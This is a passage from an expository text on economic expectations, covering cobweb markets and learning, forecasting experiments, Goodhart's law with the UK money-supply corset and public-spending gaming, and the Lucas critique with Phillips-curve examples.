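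If everyone is a tracker, whatever share people expect on average to cooperate is the share that does, so nothing pulls expectations back to any particular point. Suppose a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of a group will cooperate, but people only partly believe this, so only half that share cooperates. The public forecast is wrong, although a forecaster who knew how much people would discount it could have privately predicted seven-sixteenths and been right. Nobody has a reason to move back towards an earlier figure, because seven-sixteenths is also the share that people expected on average.

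### Reaching equilibrium by reasoning

Guesnerie asked whether growers could find the equilibrium by thought alone, before there are any past prices to learn from. He imagined them in closed rooms, all deciding at the same time how much to plant. They know the demand curve and each other's costs. They are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. In the market where the price is 12 − 0.5P, they can reason as follows:

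1. The price would be 12 even if nobody planted anything, so nobody expects more than 12.
2. Growers who expect at most 12 will plant no more than they would at 12, so the price will be at least 12 − 6 = 6.
3. Everyone can work this out, so nobody expects less than 6, and the price will be at most 12 − 3 = 9.
4. By the same argument, the price will be at least 7.5, and therefore at most 8.25.

Continuing in this way leaves only a price of 8. The steps are those of the cobweb, but growers work through them in their heads, in what Guesnerie calls "notional time". Growers who complete the reasoning plant for a price of 8 in the first year.

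The same reasoning fails when the price is 20 − 1.5P. Nobody expects more than 20, but if everyone expected 20, they would plant so much that the price would fall to zero, so the reasoning rules out no price from 0 to 20. A grower can rationally expect 3 by supposing that the others expect 11.33 because they suppose that everyone else expects 5.78, and so on, with nobody in the chain being irrational. As in the cobweb, growers can reason their way to the true forecast only if supply responds less to price than demand does.

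When the reaction is gentle near the equilibrium but steep further away, a government can help by promising to keep the price above a floor or below a ceiling. The promise rules out the extreme prices from which people's reasoning would not converge on the equilibrium. If people believe the promise, it may cost nothing, as with deposit insurance. But if the weather also affects the harvest, the government will sometimes have to pay to support the price. If b is below −1 at the equilibrium, a floor or ceiling works only if it fixes the price at exactly the equilibrium.

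Guesnerie describes his assumption as a strong form of collective rationality. It is much stronger than assuming that each grower is rational, because even a perfectly rational grower who suspects the others are careless has no reason to expect 8.

### Learning from past prices

In *Learning as a Rational Foundation for Macroeconomics and Finance* (2011), Evans and Honkapohja assume only that people forecast about as well as economists do. Economists do not know the true model of the economy either, so they estimate one from past data and revise it as new data arrive.

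In the simplest case, growers expect the average of all past prices. Suppose they do this in the market where the price is 20 − 1.5P, in which both the cobweb and pure reasoning failed. If the only past price is 7, growers expect 7 and the price is 9.5. They then expect the average, 8.25, and the price is 7.625. Their next two expectations are 8.04 and 8.02. As the record grows, each new price changes the average less, so growers stop overreacting to it.

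Learning of this kind converges with probability one if b is below 1, however negative b is, and with probability zero if b is above 1. When b is above 1, an expectation slightly above the equilibrium produces a price even further above it, which raises the average again.

Growers who learn this way mistakenly treat past prices as the product of a stable process, although their own learning has been changing that process. The mistake disappears in the long run if b is below 1 and the economy itself stays the same for long enough. If growers suspect that the economy is changing, they may sensibly give recent prices more weight. Their expectations then fluctuate around the equilibrium without quite settling on it.

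The result also depends on how people learn. Hommes and Wagener (2010), in *Does eductive stability imply evolutionary stability?*, describe a cobweb market that passes Guesnerie's test, but whose price may not converge to the equilibrium when producers choose between forecasting methods based on recent profits.

Computer scientists have proved a similar condition for statistical models that affect the data they later learn from. If a bank charges borrowers more because a model predicts that they will default, the higher charge makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on the new data, the predictions change again. Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. For a model that predicts a single average and minimises the squared error, retraining settles if the average moves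 by less than one unit when the prediction moves by one, as in the cobweb. Later work by Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues covers models that update after each new observation. Retraining arrives at the best model for the data it helps to produce, though a different model might have led to fewer defaults.

### Forecasting experiments

In the laboratory, researchers can set the reaction function and observe how people forecast. In *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, Bao and Duffy (2016) chose slopes to distinguish Guesnerie's condition from the learning condition. Participants forecast a price that they knew would equal 60 plus b times the average forecast, plus a small random shock. The slope b was −0.5, −0.9, −2 or −4, which put the equilibrium at 40, 31.58, 20 or 12. Some participants forecast in groups of three, while others were alone in their market, so only their own forecast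 affected the price.

In Bao and Duffy's experiment, prices reliably reached the equilibrium when both learning and reasoning were predicted to lead there. Some markets reached it in the first period, as they would if participants had reasoned their way there, and others took much longer. When only learning was predicted to succeed, most groups of three failed to converge within 50 periods. Participants who were alone did not have this trouble, although the arithmetic was the same, so the difficulty must have come from having to guess what others would do. Bao and Duffy could classify most participants as either learners or reasoners, in roughly equal numbers.

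People can also reach the equilibrium when they know less. Bao, Dai and Duffy (2024), in *Least Squares Learning?*, gave participants the correct form of the equation without its numbers and let them adjust their own estimates over 50 periods. The price forecasts of 97.8 per cent of participants converged to the equilibrium by a weak standard.

The best-known experiment compares markets in which high forecasts lower the price with markets in which they raise it. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) found that prices converged quickly in the first kind, and that large fluctuations and lasting departures from equilibrium were likely in the second. An earlier paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), describes how the experiment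 was run. In Amsterdam in 2003, 78 participants, mostly students, forecast prices for 50 periods in 13 markets of six people. They earned up to half a euro per forecast, depending on its accuracy. They did not know the price equations and could not see each other's forecasts.

In six markets, which resembled the wheat market, the price was 60 − (20/21)(average forecast − 60), plus a small random shock. In the other seven, which resembled a stock market, the sign before 20/21 was a plus. The equilibrium price was 60 in both kinds of market.

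The size of the slope, about 0.95, was deliberate. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), which studies the same two markets with AI agents in place of the students, explains that a slope below 1 makes the equilibrium stable, while one close to 1 slows convergence enough for researchers to see how expectations change. If everyone had used the last price as their forecast, the gap between the price and 60 would have shrunk by about 5 per cent per period in both kinds of market.

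In the wheat-like markets, participants did much better than that, and prices were usually close to 60 well before the tenth period. In the stock-like markets, participants soon agreed with each other, but on the wrong price. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) shows a market where forecasts converged on about 30 within two or three periods. Prices then drifted slowly above and below 60, and in some markets it was unclear whether they would ever settle.

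This happens because the two markets respond differently when everybody makes the same mistake. If all six participants forecast 40 in the wheat-like market, the price is about 79, and they have to revise their forecasts. In the stock-like market, the same forecasts produce a price of about 41, so the participants are almost right and earn nearly the full payment, even though 40 is 20 below the equilibrium. Hommes adds that trend-following forecasting rules do well in such markets, because other people who follow the trend push the price further in the same direction. Everyone's errors are then strongly correlated, which is the case that Muth had set aside.

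Participants in these markets did not know enough to calculate 60, but those in an experiment that Hommes and colleagues published in 2008 did. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes the design and uses it with AI agents. In each market, six people forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. They knew that it paid an average dividend of 3 and that the interest rate was 5 per cent, so they could have worked out its fundamental value, 3/0.05 = 60. Bubbles formed in most of the markets anyway. Knowing the equilibrium price is of little use to someone who thinks everybody else will forecast 100.

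These experiments support rational expectations as a description of where prices end up in markets like the one for wheat, if the reaction is not too steep. They are evidence against it in markets where people profit by agreeing with each other. Small groups of students are an imperfect guide to professional traders, who have more at stake and more experience, but both groups have the same incentive to predict what others in their market will do.

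### People who have not heard

All these theories assume that people pay attention. People cannot react to a published regularity they have never heard of, and many households know very little about economic policy. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has publicly aimed for 2 per cent inflation since 2012. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber have found in surveys that most American households cannot name this figure.

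*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen households different information about inflation. On average, people told only the central bank's inflation target changed their expectations about as much as people who read the bank's full policy statement. Those who read a news article about the bank's meeting changed theirs about half as much.

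Hearing the inflation target changed households' expectations even though it had been public for years, which should hardly have happened if they had rational expectations in Muth's sense. Muth's profit argument may explain the result. A family that misjudges inflation by a few points may lose little in a normal year, so it has little reason to read policy statements, while a bond trader who makes the same mistake can lose a great deal of money.

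## Goodhart's law: statistical relationships used as policy targets

A central bank can use a statistical regularity to try to control the economy as well as to forecast it. If spending has risen and fallen with the amount of money in the economy, the bank may try to limit spending, and so inflation, by limiting the amount of money. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

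Goodhart later described the law, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), as a throwaway line based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind Robert Lucas's argument about policy and expectations. He had observed that central banks tended to target whichever measure of money had the most stable past relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes a milder version in which Goodhart wrote that past relationships depended on the policy aims of their time, so nobody could be sure that they would continue if those aims changed.

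### The money demand equation

People hold money because it is convenient for making payments, and they give up the interest or goods they could have had instead. A money demand equation estimates how much they want to hold. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, used one of this form:

log M* = a₀ + a₁ log Y + a₂ log P + a₃ log(1 + r)

M* is the amount of money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on other assets. Because the equation is in logarithms, a₁ is the percentage by which desired money rises when real income rises by 1 per cent. Higher interest rates on other assets make money less attractive to hold, so a₃ should be negative. People adjust gradually, closing a fixed share of the gap between actual and desired money each quarter.

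The Bank estimated such equations for two measures of money, M1 (cash and current accounts) and M3 (which also includes deposits that pay interest). In Hacche's estimates for 1963 to 1971, people closed about 36 per cent of the gap in M3 each quarter. A 1 per cent rise in real income raised M3 by 0.16 per cent at once and by 0.45 per cent eventually. An earlier Bank paper, published in March 1972, had concluded that equations of this kind were accurate enough to guide monetary policy.

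By then the banking system had changed. In September 1971 the authorities introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which removed the ceilings on bank lending and ended the agreement by which the largest banks had fixed their interest rates. These banks began to compete for large deposits.

Hacche used the pre-reform equations to forecast the next ten quarters. The forecasts of M3 growth were too low in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. One quarterly forecast of companies' M3 holdings was off by more than 11 per cent. The M1 equation did much better, with only two large errors. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent and companies' M3 holdings by about 100 per cent.

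In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) traces much of the surge to the gap between the interest rates on loans and deposits. The banks' agreement had kept this gap constant, so nobody could estimate its effect from past data. If a company can borrow at 10 per cent and deposits pay 6 per cent, it will use its own deposits to pay bills before it borrows. If deposits pay 10.5 per cent, it can borrow £1 million, deposit it and earn £5,000 a year. Bank lending and M3 both rise by £1 million, although the company has bought nothing. Bankers called this "round-tripping", and it was profitable at times in 1972 and 1973.

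Goodhart warned the Bank in February 1971 that the reform might shift M3 by large and uncertain amounts that meant little for the economy, and he advised concentrating on M1. The paper that went to the Treasury toned this down and pointed out instead that imposing lending ceilings had never detectably affected M3, which suggested that removing them would not either. But the earlier ceilings had operated alongside the interest rate agreement, and the reform abolished both.

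### The corset

M3 grew by 28 per cent in 1973. The prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted to slow it without raising interest rates further, and the Bank asked Goodhart for a way to do so. In a memo that November, Goodhart proposed penalising banks for taking in too many new interest-bearing deposits. He described the main aim as "presentational", meaning that measured money would grow more slowly, with little or no effect on the real economy. A colleague named the scheme the corset because it would hide the flab.

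Under the supplementary special deposits scheme, a bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than an allowed rate had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest (Bank of England, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, 1982). The required amount was 5 per cent of the first slice of excess deposits, 25 per cent of the next and 50 per cent of the rest. A bank in the 50 per cent band that took in another £100 could therefore lend only £50 of it. If it paid depositors 15 per cent, it would have to charge borrowers 30 per cent just to cover the interest.

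Banks and their customers found a cheaper way to do the same business:

1. A company wants to borrow £1 million, but a loan would require its bank to take in more deposits and pay the penalty.
2. The company instead writes a bill, a promise to pay £1 million in, say, three months.
3. The bank guarantees the bill for a fee. The guarantee is not a deposit, so it does not count towards the bank's limit or towards M3.
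4. Another company with spare cash buys the bill. It is about as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit from the bank, which would have counted.

The borrower gets its money and the lender has a liquid asset, but measured money has not grown. The Bank called the bills held outside the banking system the "bill leak", and it followed the corset closely:

| Corset in force | Bill leak around the start | Bill leak at its highest or at the end |
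|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | £350 million | £500 million |
| November 1976 to August 1977 | £320 million | £430 million |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £150 million | nearly £2,700 million |

Banks also prepared for the corset. When they expected it to return, they had a reason to expand their deposits first, because it limited growth relative to a recent base. Between the corset's second and third periods, the deposits it covered grew by 21 per cent, while sterling M3, which excludes foreign currency deposits, grew by 14 per cent. The authorities responded by backdating the base for the third period to months before the announcement.

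The government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, so British companies could deposit and borrow abroad, where the corset did not apply. It ended the corset the following June. Sterling M3 grew by more than 5 per cent in the month to mid-July 1980 and by more than 7 per cent over three months, compared with a government target range of 7 to 11 per cent a year. Private deposits rose by £3,000 million in that month while the bill leak fell by £1,000 million, so returning bills could account for only about a third of the rise. The rest included both new growth and business returning from other channels, and the Bank had great difficulty telling them apart.

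This was awkward for a government that hoped to lower inflation partly by convincing people it would hit its monetary targets. *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the policy, concludes that the government had chosen the wrong measure of money.

Better statistics could have solved only part of the problem. Analysts were already adding the published bill figures to sterling M3 themselves. The Bank thought that if it had extended the controls to bills, companies would have lent to each other directly, which is harder to measure. It doubted that money could be defined in a way that would stop people from developing close substitutes.

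### What broke the relationship

The failure of the M3 equation is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than its fame suggests. Britain had no published target for M3 until 1976, more than four years after the forecasts began to go wrong. The authorities watched M3 closely before then but had not committed to a figure for its growth.

The oil shock cannot explain how the failure began either, because oil prices jumped in late 1973 and the M3 forecasts had been too low since the end of 1971. The reform fits the timing much better. It also explains why the M1 equation held up, since M1 excluded the deposits banks had started to compete for. Hacche adds that money in Canada behaved similarly after a similar reform in 1967. Canada did not adopt a monetary target until 1975, so deregulation seems able to break such a relationship without a target.

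A related explanation is financial innovation. In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor estimated an equation for sterling M3 from 1964 to 1985 that included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. The equation showed no sign of a break after the 1971 reform and forecast well for the last five years of the period. The underlying relationship may therefore have survived, with the earlier equations having left something out. But this would have been little help to the Bank in 1972, because banks had not yet introduced those accounts.

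Coghlan, in *A transactions demand for money*, questions whether there was a general breakdown. The early equations for M1 had never been stable in a strict statistical sense, because the data from the 1960s varied too little. Using data up to 1976 and allowing different delays for income, prices and interest rates, Coghlan found a stable relationship. Goodhart's law would predict this stability, because the authorities had not tried to control M1. But the same stability would also be expected if deregulation caused the breakdowns that did occur, and the British data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

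The corset is better evidence, because the authorities switched it on and off three times. The bill leak grew each time the corset was on and shrank after each of the last two periods. Other things changed too, especially in 1979, but they are unlikely to have followed the same timetable.

### Strathern's and Campbell's versions

Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in a 1997 article about audits of British universities, following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Her claim is about how well a number measures what it is supposed to measure, whereas Goodhart's is about the relationship between two quantities. During the round-tripping of 1973, for example, M3 was still an accurate count of real deposits, but it had stopped moving with spending as it used to.

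Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in full in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). If teachers raise test scores by drilling pupils on old papers, the scores become a worse guide to what pupils know, as Strathern's version implies. If the drilling replaces lessons, the pupils also learn less.

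### Which failures need people to know

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal when policymakers target the measure. Two of these can happen even if nobody reacts to the policy.

A statistical relationship can seem to weaken after policymakers choose it as a target because the best score on a noisy measure is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a central bank compares three measures of money, each of which predicts income with a typical error of 2 per cent in the long run. Over a short record, chance makes the errors look like 1, 2 and 3 per cent. The bank adopts the first measure, and its error then returns to 2 per cent, although the economy has not changed. Since central banks picked the measures with the most stable records, some of the deterioration that Goodhart noticed may have had this cause.

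A statistical relationship can also fail when policy pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Suppose that x kilograms of fertiliser per hectare produce 3 + 0.04x − 0.0001x² tonnes of wheat. A ministry that has seen only the harvests of 3 tonnes at 0 kilograms and 4.75 tonnes at 50 might draw a straight line through them and expect 13.5 tonnes at 300 kilograms. The harvest would be 6 tonnes, less than the 7 that farmers would get with 200 kilograms. The forecast would be wrong even if no farmer had heard of the ministry's plan.

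A policymaker can also mistake the cause. Steele imagines a government that notices that births follow sales of wedding rings and restricts the sales to slow population growth. If every 1,000 rings have been followed by 600 births, the government might expect 500 rings to mean 300 births. But couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying, so there may still be 600. This can happen even if couples don't know why rings are scarce. A policy can also alter a relationship that the policymaker understood correctly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses data on wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

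The remaining kind of Goodhart effect requires other people with aims of their own. Suppose companies hold £100 million in bank deposits and £2 million in bills, and want another £10 million of credit. A rule limits deposit growth to 4 per cent, so the banks take £4 million as deposits and arrange the other £6 million as bills. Measured money grows by 4 per cent, while deposits and bills together grow by almost 10 per cent. Manheim and Garrabrant also cite a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

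Even people who game a policy need not know about any statistical relationship. The cobra breeders had to know about the reward, and the banks had to know about the penalty. The company that bought a bill needed to know only its price and who had guaranteed it. The wheat growers in the earlier sections, by contrast, changed their planting because they had learned what an economist expected. Companies changed their deposits in 1972 because interest rates had changed, and would have done the same if the Bank had never published an equation.

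### Gaming in public spending figures

Governments can also game their own targets. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska examine three British cases, using official documents and more than 100 interviews. They define gaming as bending the way officials calculate a number, without clearly breaking the law or clearly seeking personal gain. In each case, officials had a reason to move spending from one category to another.

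The first case is Britain's promise to spend at least 0.7 per cent of national income on overseas aid and 2 per cent of GDP on defence. In 2017 a minister told Parliament that more than £100 million of government spending would count as aid, which helped to meet the aid target without a matching increase in the aid department's budget. Britain also added war pensions, contributions to UN peacekeeping and the pensions of retired civilian staff to its defence figures for 2015. NATO's rules allowed this, but the additions made the figures hard to compare with those of earlier years.

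Limits on public debt created the opposite incentive. Under the Private Finance Initiative, a private contractor borrowed the money to build a hospital or school, and the government paid for it over 25 to 30 years. The national accounts did not count the contractor's borrowing as government debt. Investment under the scheme peaked at £8.6 billion in 2007/08, and up to £33 billion of these liabilities were still excluded from that measure of debt in 2016/17. The scheme also had the legitimate purpose of making contractors bear the cost of delays and overruns, so its growth alone does not prove gaming.

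The third case followed an accounting reform in the early 2000s that charged departments for non-cash costs, such as the wear on equipment. The Ministry of Defence understood that it could spend any savings on these costs as cash, and in 2003 it planned to transfer £1 billion a year for three years. The Treasury judged that 35 per cent of this sum came from accounting changes contrived to show savings. The Treasury was a party to the dispute, but the ministry clearly had an incentive to report lower non-cash costs.

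These cases support Strathern's claim better than Goodhart's. The spending figures became less informative once something depended on them, but no statistical relationship between economic quantities broke down. The cases also cannot show how common gaming is, because Hood and Piotrowska chose them to illustrate it.

### When the target is the goal itself

Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said that central banks had not left monetary targets, "rather they left us". Many central banks later adopted inflation targets, as Britain did in 1992. A monetary target is useful only if money and inflation keep moving together. A central bank that hits an inflation target has achieved its goal even if the demand for money has shifted, because it wants low inflation for its own sake. Public knowledge of the target may even help, since firms and workers who expect 2 per cent inflation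 can set prices and wages accordingly.

The central bank still needs proxies to reach its target. Interest rates take a year or more to affect inflation, so the central bank must act on a forecast. *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, from CERF, an economic research centre in California, points out that forecasting inflation from economic indicators has proved difficult.

Successful policy can make an indicator look useless. Suppose inflation is 2 per cent when money grows at its normal rate, and every extra point of money growth adds half a point of inflation. If money grows four points faster than normal, inflation will be 4 per cent unless the central bank acts. A bank that knows this raises interest rates just enough to bring inflation back to 2 per cent. If it does so every time, the data show no relationship between inflation and money growth. The relationship would reappear if the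 bank stopped responding. The regularity has disappeared because the bank used it for control, as Goodhart predicted, even though nobody gamed the indicator.

An inflation target can also become a proxy again if people expect it to secure more than low inflation. Chadha (2015), in *Where the Great Experiment went Wrong*, recalls that people came to take low and stable inflation as a sign that the whole economy was in balance. But financial risks can build up during a boom while inflation stays low, so a central bank that hits its inflation target every year may still face a banking crisis.

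## The Lucas critique: how a new policy changes the relationships it relied on

Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships tended to break down when policymakers relied on them, but he offered little explanation. The American economist Robert Lucas supplied one in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, written in 1973 and published in 1976. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that when a government chooses a new policy using equations estimated from past data, the policy can change the behaviour that produced the data. The equations will then wrongly predict the policy's effects.

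Lucas condensed this into a "single syllogism", which Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues (2017) quote in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*. In plain words:

1. The equations in an economic model describe what people decide to do.
2. People's best decision depends on how they expect prices, taxes, interest rates and so on to behave.
3. A new policy changes how these things behave, so it changes people's decisions and therefore the equations.

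Thomas Sargent, who developed these ideas with Lucas, compared the problem to a change in football's offside rule. Someone who had watched hundreds of matches could predict where the players would stand, but only until the rule changed, because the players had chosen their positions to suit the old one.

Lucas accepted that the existing models could forecast well in the short run. An equation can keep working as long as policy follows its usual pattern. He objected to using it to compare the usual pattern of policy with a different one.

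Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, writes the argument as two equations:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, uₜ)

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, vₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and inflation, x is what the policymaker controls, such as an interest rate, and u and v are random shocks. The numbers in λ describe the policy rule, which is how the policymaker systematically responds to the economy. The numbers in θ describe how everyone else behaves. Economists had estimated θ from past data and kept it fixed while trying out different policies, but Lucas argued that θ depends on λ.

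People can stop an equation from holding in this way without knowing that it exists, as the banks did when they got round the corset. They only have to respond to the new policy, or to the prices that result from it.

Lucas acknowledged that earlier economists had seen the problem. In 1938 Ragnar Frisch used it to criticise Jan Tinbergen's statistical models. Frisch called a relationship "autonomous" if it would still hold when other parts of the economy changed. Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with a car. A driver can measure how the car's speed on a flat road depends on the pressure on the accelerator, but even very accurate measurements will be useless once something changes in the engine. Tinbergen discussed changes in structure as a difficulty that arose in particular cases, such as a tax reform, whereas Lucas claimed that it would arise with any change of policy.

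### Deriving the critique from the Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Economists soon found a similar relationship between inflation and unemployment, which they call the Phillips curve. Many concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 objected that the relationship depends on how much inflation people expect.

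Suppose they are right, and that unemployment, in per cent, is

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

One reason for such a relationship is that firms and workers agree on wages in advance. If they expect prices to rise by 2 per cent but prices rise by 6 per cent, labour is cheap compared with what firms can charge for their products, so firms hire more people.

Inflation has averaged 2 per cent for many years, with random ups and downs, so people always expect 2. Substituting 2 for expected inflation gives

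unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

An economist who plots the data will find this line. It is a reduced-form relationship, meaning that economists estimate it from data without separating out the decisions and expectations behind it. The line implies that unemployment would be 3 per cent if inflation were 6 per cent, so the government raises inflation to 6 per cent and keeps it there. In the first year people still expect 2 per cent inflation, and unemployment does fall to 3 per cent. But once people expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 6), or 5 per cent, while inflation remains at 6 per cent instead of the original 2.

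How long the gain lasts depends on how people form their expectations. If they correct half of their error each year, they expect inflation of 2, 4, 5 and then 5.5 per cent over the first four years, and unemployment is 3, 4, 4.5 and then 4.75 per cent. If the government announces its plan and everyone believes it, there is no gain even in the first year.

The original equation, which includes expected inflation, remains correct throughout, but the line the economist fitted to the data fails because its constant included the old expectation of 2 per cent inflation.

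### How the policy rule gets into the coefficients

Many models of the time added last year's inflation to the equation as a stand-in for expectations. This does not avoid the problem, because the right weight for last year's inflation also depends on policy.

Suppose inflation still averages 2 per cent, but each year a share r of last year's deviation from 2 remains. If inflation was 4 per cent last year, people sensibly expect 2.6 per cent this year when r is 0.3, and 3.8 per cent when r is 0.9. The central bank strongly influences r, which will be low if the bank quickly brings inflation back to 2 per cent and high if it lets inflation drift.

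Expected inflation is then 2(1 − r) + r × last year's inflation. Putting this into the original equation gives

unemployment = 5 + (1 − r) − 0.5 × inflation + 0.5r × last year's inflation.

The coefficient on last year's inflation is 0.5r, so it is 0.15 if r is 0.3 and 0.45 if r is 0.9, although unemployment responds to unexpected inflation in the same way in both cases. An economist who estimated the equation under one policy rule would have the wrong coefficient for the other.

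The table shows what an economist would predict from each equation if the government held inflation at 6 per cent permanently. The correct prediction is always 5 per cent.

| Persistence of inflation, r | Constant in the estimated equation | Coefficient on last year's inflation | Predicted unemployment at 6% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 0.15 | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.45 | 4.8% |

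The error is largest where policy has kept inflation most stable. People there have good reason to ignore a single year of high inflation, so the data contain almost no information about how they would respond if high inflation became permanent.

The Phillips curve was one of Lucas's three examples. Another was consumer spending, which depends on the income people expect to have over many years. Suppose changes in income have usually lasted, and people have spent 90 per cent of any increase. A government that expects them to spend 90 per cent of a one-off tax rebate will overestimate their spending, because people who know the money will not come again have reason to save much of it.

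### The dispute over the 1970s

Lucas's argument became influential partly because the Phillips curve seemed to have vanished. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, report that US inflation reached 12 per cent in late 1974 and more than 14 per cent in March 1980, while unemployment rose to 9 per cent in 1975, a combination economists called stagflation. In 1979 Lucas and Sargent described it as an "econometric failure on a grand scale" for the models governments had been using. In their view, policy had become more inflationary, people had come to expect this, and the old relationship between inflation and unemployment had shifted.

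Most of the economists who had built those models were Keynesians, who favoured using government spending and interest rates to steady the economy. They generally accepted Lucas's logic but not his account of the 1970s. Franco Modigliani said his objection was one "of applications" and not of principles. Edmond Malinvaud thought that people consider a policy change only when it affects them directly, which fits the evidence that many households don't know their central bank's inflation target.

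The Keynesians' main alternative explanation was a series of supply shocks, sudden rises in the cost of oil and food. Lawrence Klein showed that in a large model built at the Wharton School, a change in government spending moved inflation and unemployment in opposite directions, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised them together. Otto Eckstein simulated six kinds of shock in another large model, and only an energy crisis raised both. Alan Blinder argued that the main models fitted the 1970s fairly well once they included supply shocks and expected inflation.

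These simulations show that oil could have caused stagflation, but they are weak evidence that people's behaviour had not changed. The models kept behaviour fixed, so they could not test whether it had shifted. Inflation had also risen to nearly 6 per cent by 1970, well before the oil price jumped in late 1973. By adding expected inflation to the Phillips curve, Blinder also conceded much of what Friedman and Phelps had argued.

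Blinder also tested the critique directly. Turning the equation from the worked example round gives

inflation = expected inflation + 10 − 2 × unemployment,

and if people base their expectations on last year's inflation, its coefficient is now r itself. If policy became more inflationary in the 1970s and inflation became more persistent, the coefficients on past inflation should have changed. Blinder estimated equations of this kind on US data from 1955 to 1987 and found no statistically significant change.

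Stanley Fischer, another Keynesian, argued with Lucas about the evidence in letters in 1981 and 1982. Lucas claimed that there was "a mountain of evidence" for the critique, and Fischer replied that this evidence consisted of "examples, not empirical demonstrations". Lucas then separated two questions: whether the models were unreliable guides to new policies, and whether this flaw was the main cause of their poor forecasts in the 1970s. The supply shocks are a good reason to doubt that it was the main cause, but they have little bearing on the first question, since a model can miss an oil shock and also be wrong about the effects of a new policy.

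A similar dispute followed the inflation that began in 2021. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that most of the initial surge in the United States came from energy prices, food prices and shortages. As in the 1970s, identifying the sources of inflation does not establish how people would respond to a different policy rule.

### The Volcker disinflation as a test

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, sharply tightened monetary policy and began to target the money supply instead of interest rates. This was a large, well-publicised change on a known date, so if Lucas was right, equations estimated from earlier data should have failed afterwards.

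Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* (1984), tested two of these relationships. One was a Phillips curve for wages that the builders of a large commercial model had estimated in 1978. The other was an equation from the Federal Reserve's model for the term structure of interest rates, the relationship between rates on short and long loans. Blanchard re-estimated both equations, adding one year of data at a time. The Phillips curve hardly changed, at least until 1982, but the term structure equation clearly did.

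The critique should be easiest to confirm in the bond market. The interest rate on a ten-year bond is roughly the average of the one-year rates that investors expect over the decade. Suppose the one-year rate rises by 2 points. The ten-year rate should rise by 0.2 points if investors expect the increase to last one year, and by 1 point if they expect it to last five. The relationship between short and long rates therefore depends on how long the central bank usually keeps rates high, which bond traders watch closely.

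Blanchard suggested that the Phillips curve might have stayed the same because people had not changed how they formed expectations, or because expectations had little influence on wages. If people had merely been slow to adjust their expectations, a longer-lasting policy could still have shifted the curve.

Goutsmedt and colleagues also describe a 1982 study by Robert Gordon and Stephen King. Gordon and King found a break in 1967 in how the Federal Reserve managed the money supply, but none in their equation for inflation. They concluded that reducing inflation would lower output by about as much as past experience implied, and later studies found that it did.

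Bennett McCallum objected in 1984 that a new policy should change people's behaviour only if they believe it will last. In the worked example, suppose the central bank announces that it will cut inflation from 6 per cent to 2, and does so. If people believe the announcement, unemployment stays at 5 per cent. If they still expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment rises to 7 per cent. Unemployment rose sharply during Volcker's disinflation, so either people did not believe him or they did not base their wages on what they believed.

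McCallum's objection is reasonable, but it makes the critique hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any stable equation by supposing that people did not believe the policy. Testing the critique therefore requires a separate measure of belief, such as a survey or the price of long-term bonds. Blanchard's second result suggests that bond traders, at least, had noticed the change.

### Testing whole models

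Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested complete models on US data from 1966 to 1997. In their backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on past values and on the interest rate. Their forward-looking models instead include people's rational expectations of future inflation and output. Economists had developed this second type in response to Lucas. All the models used the same equation for how the Federal Reserve set interest rates.

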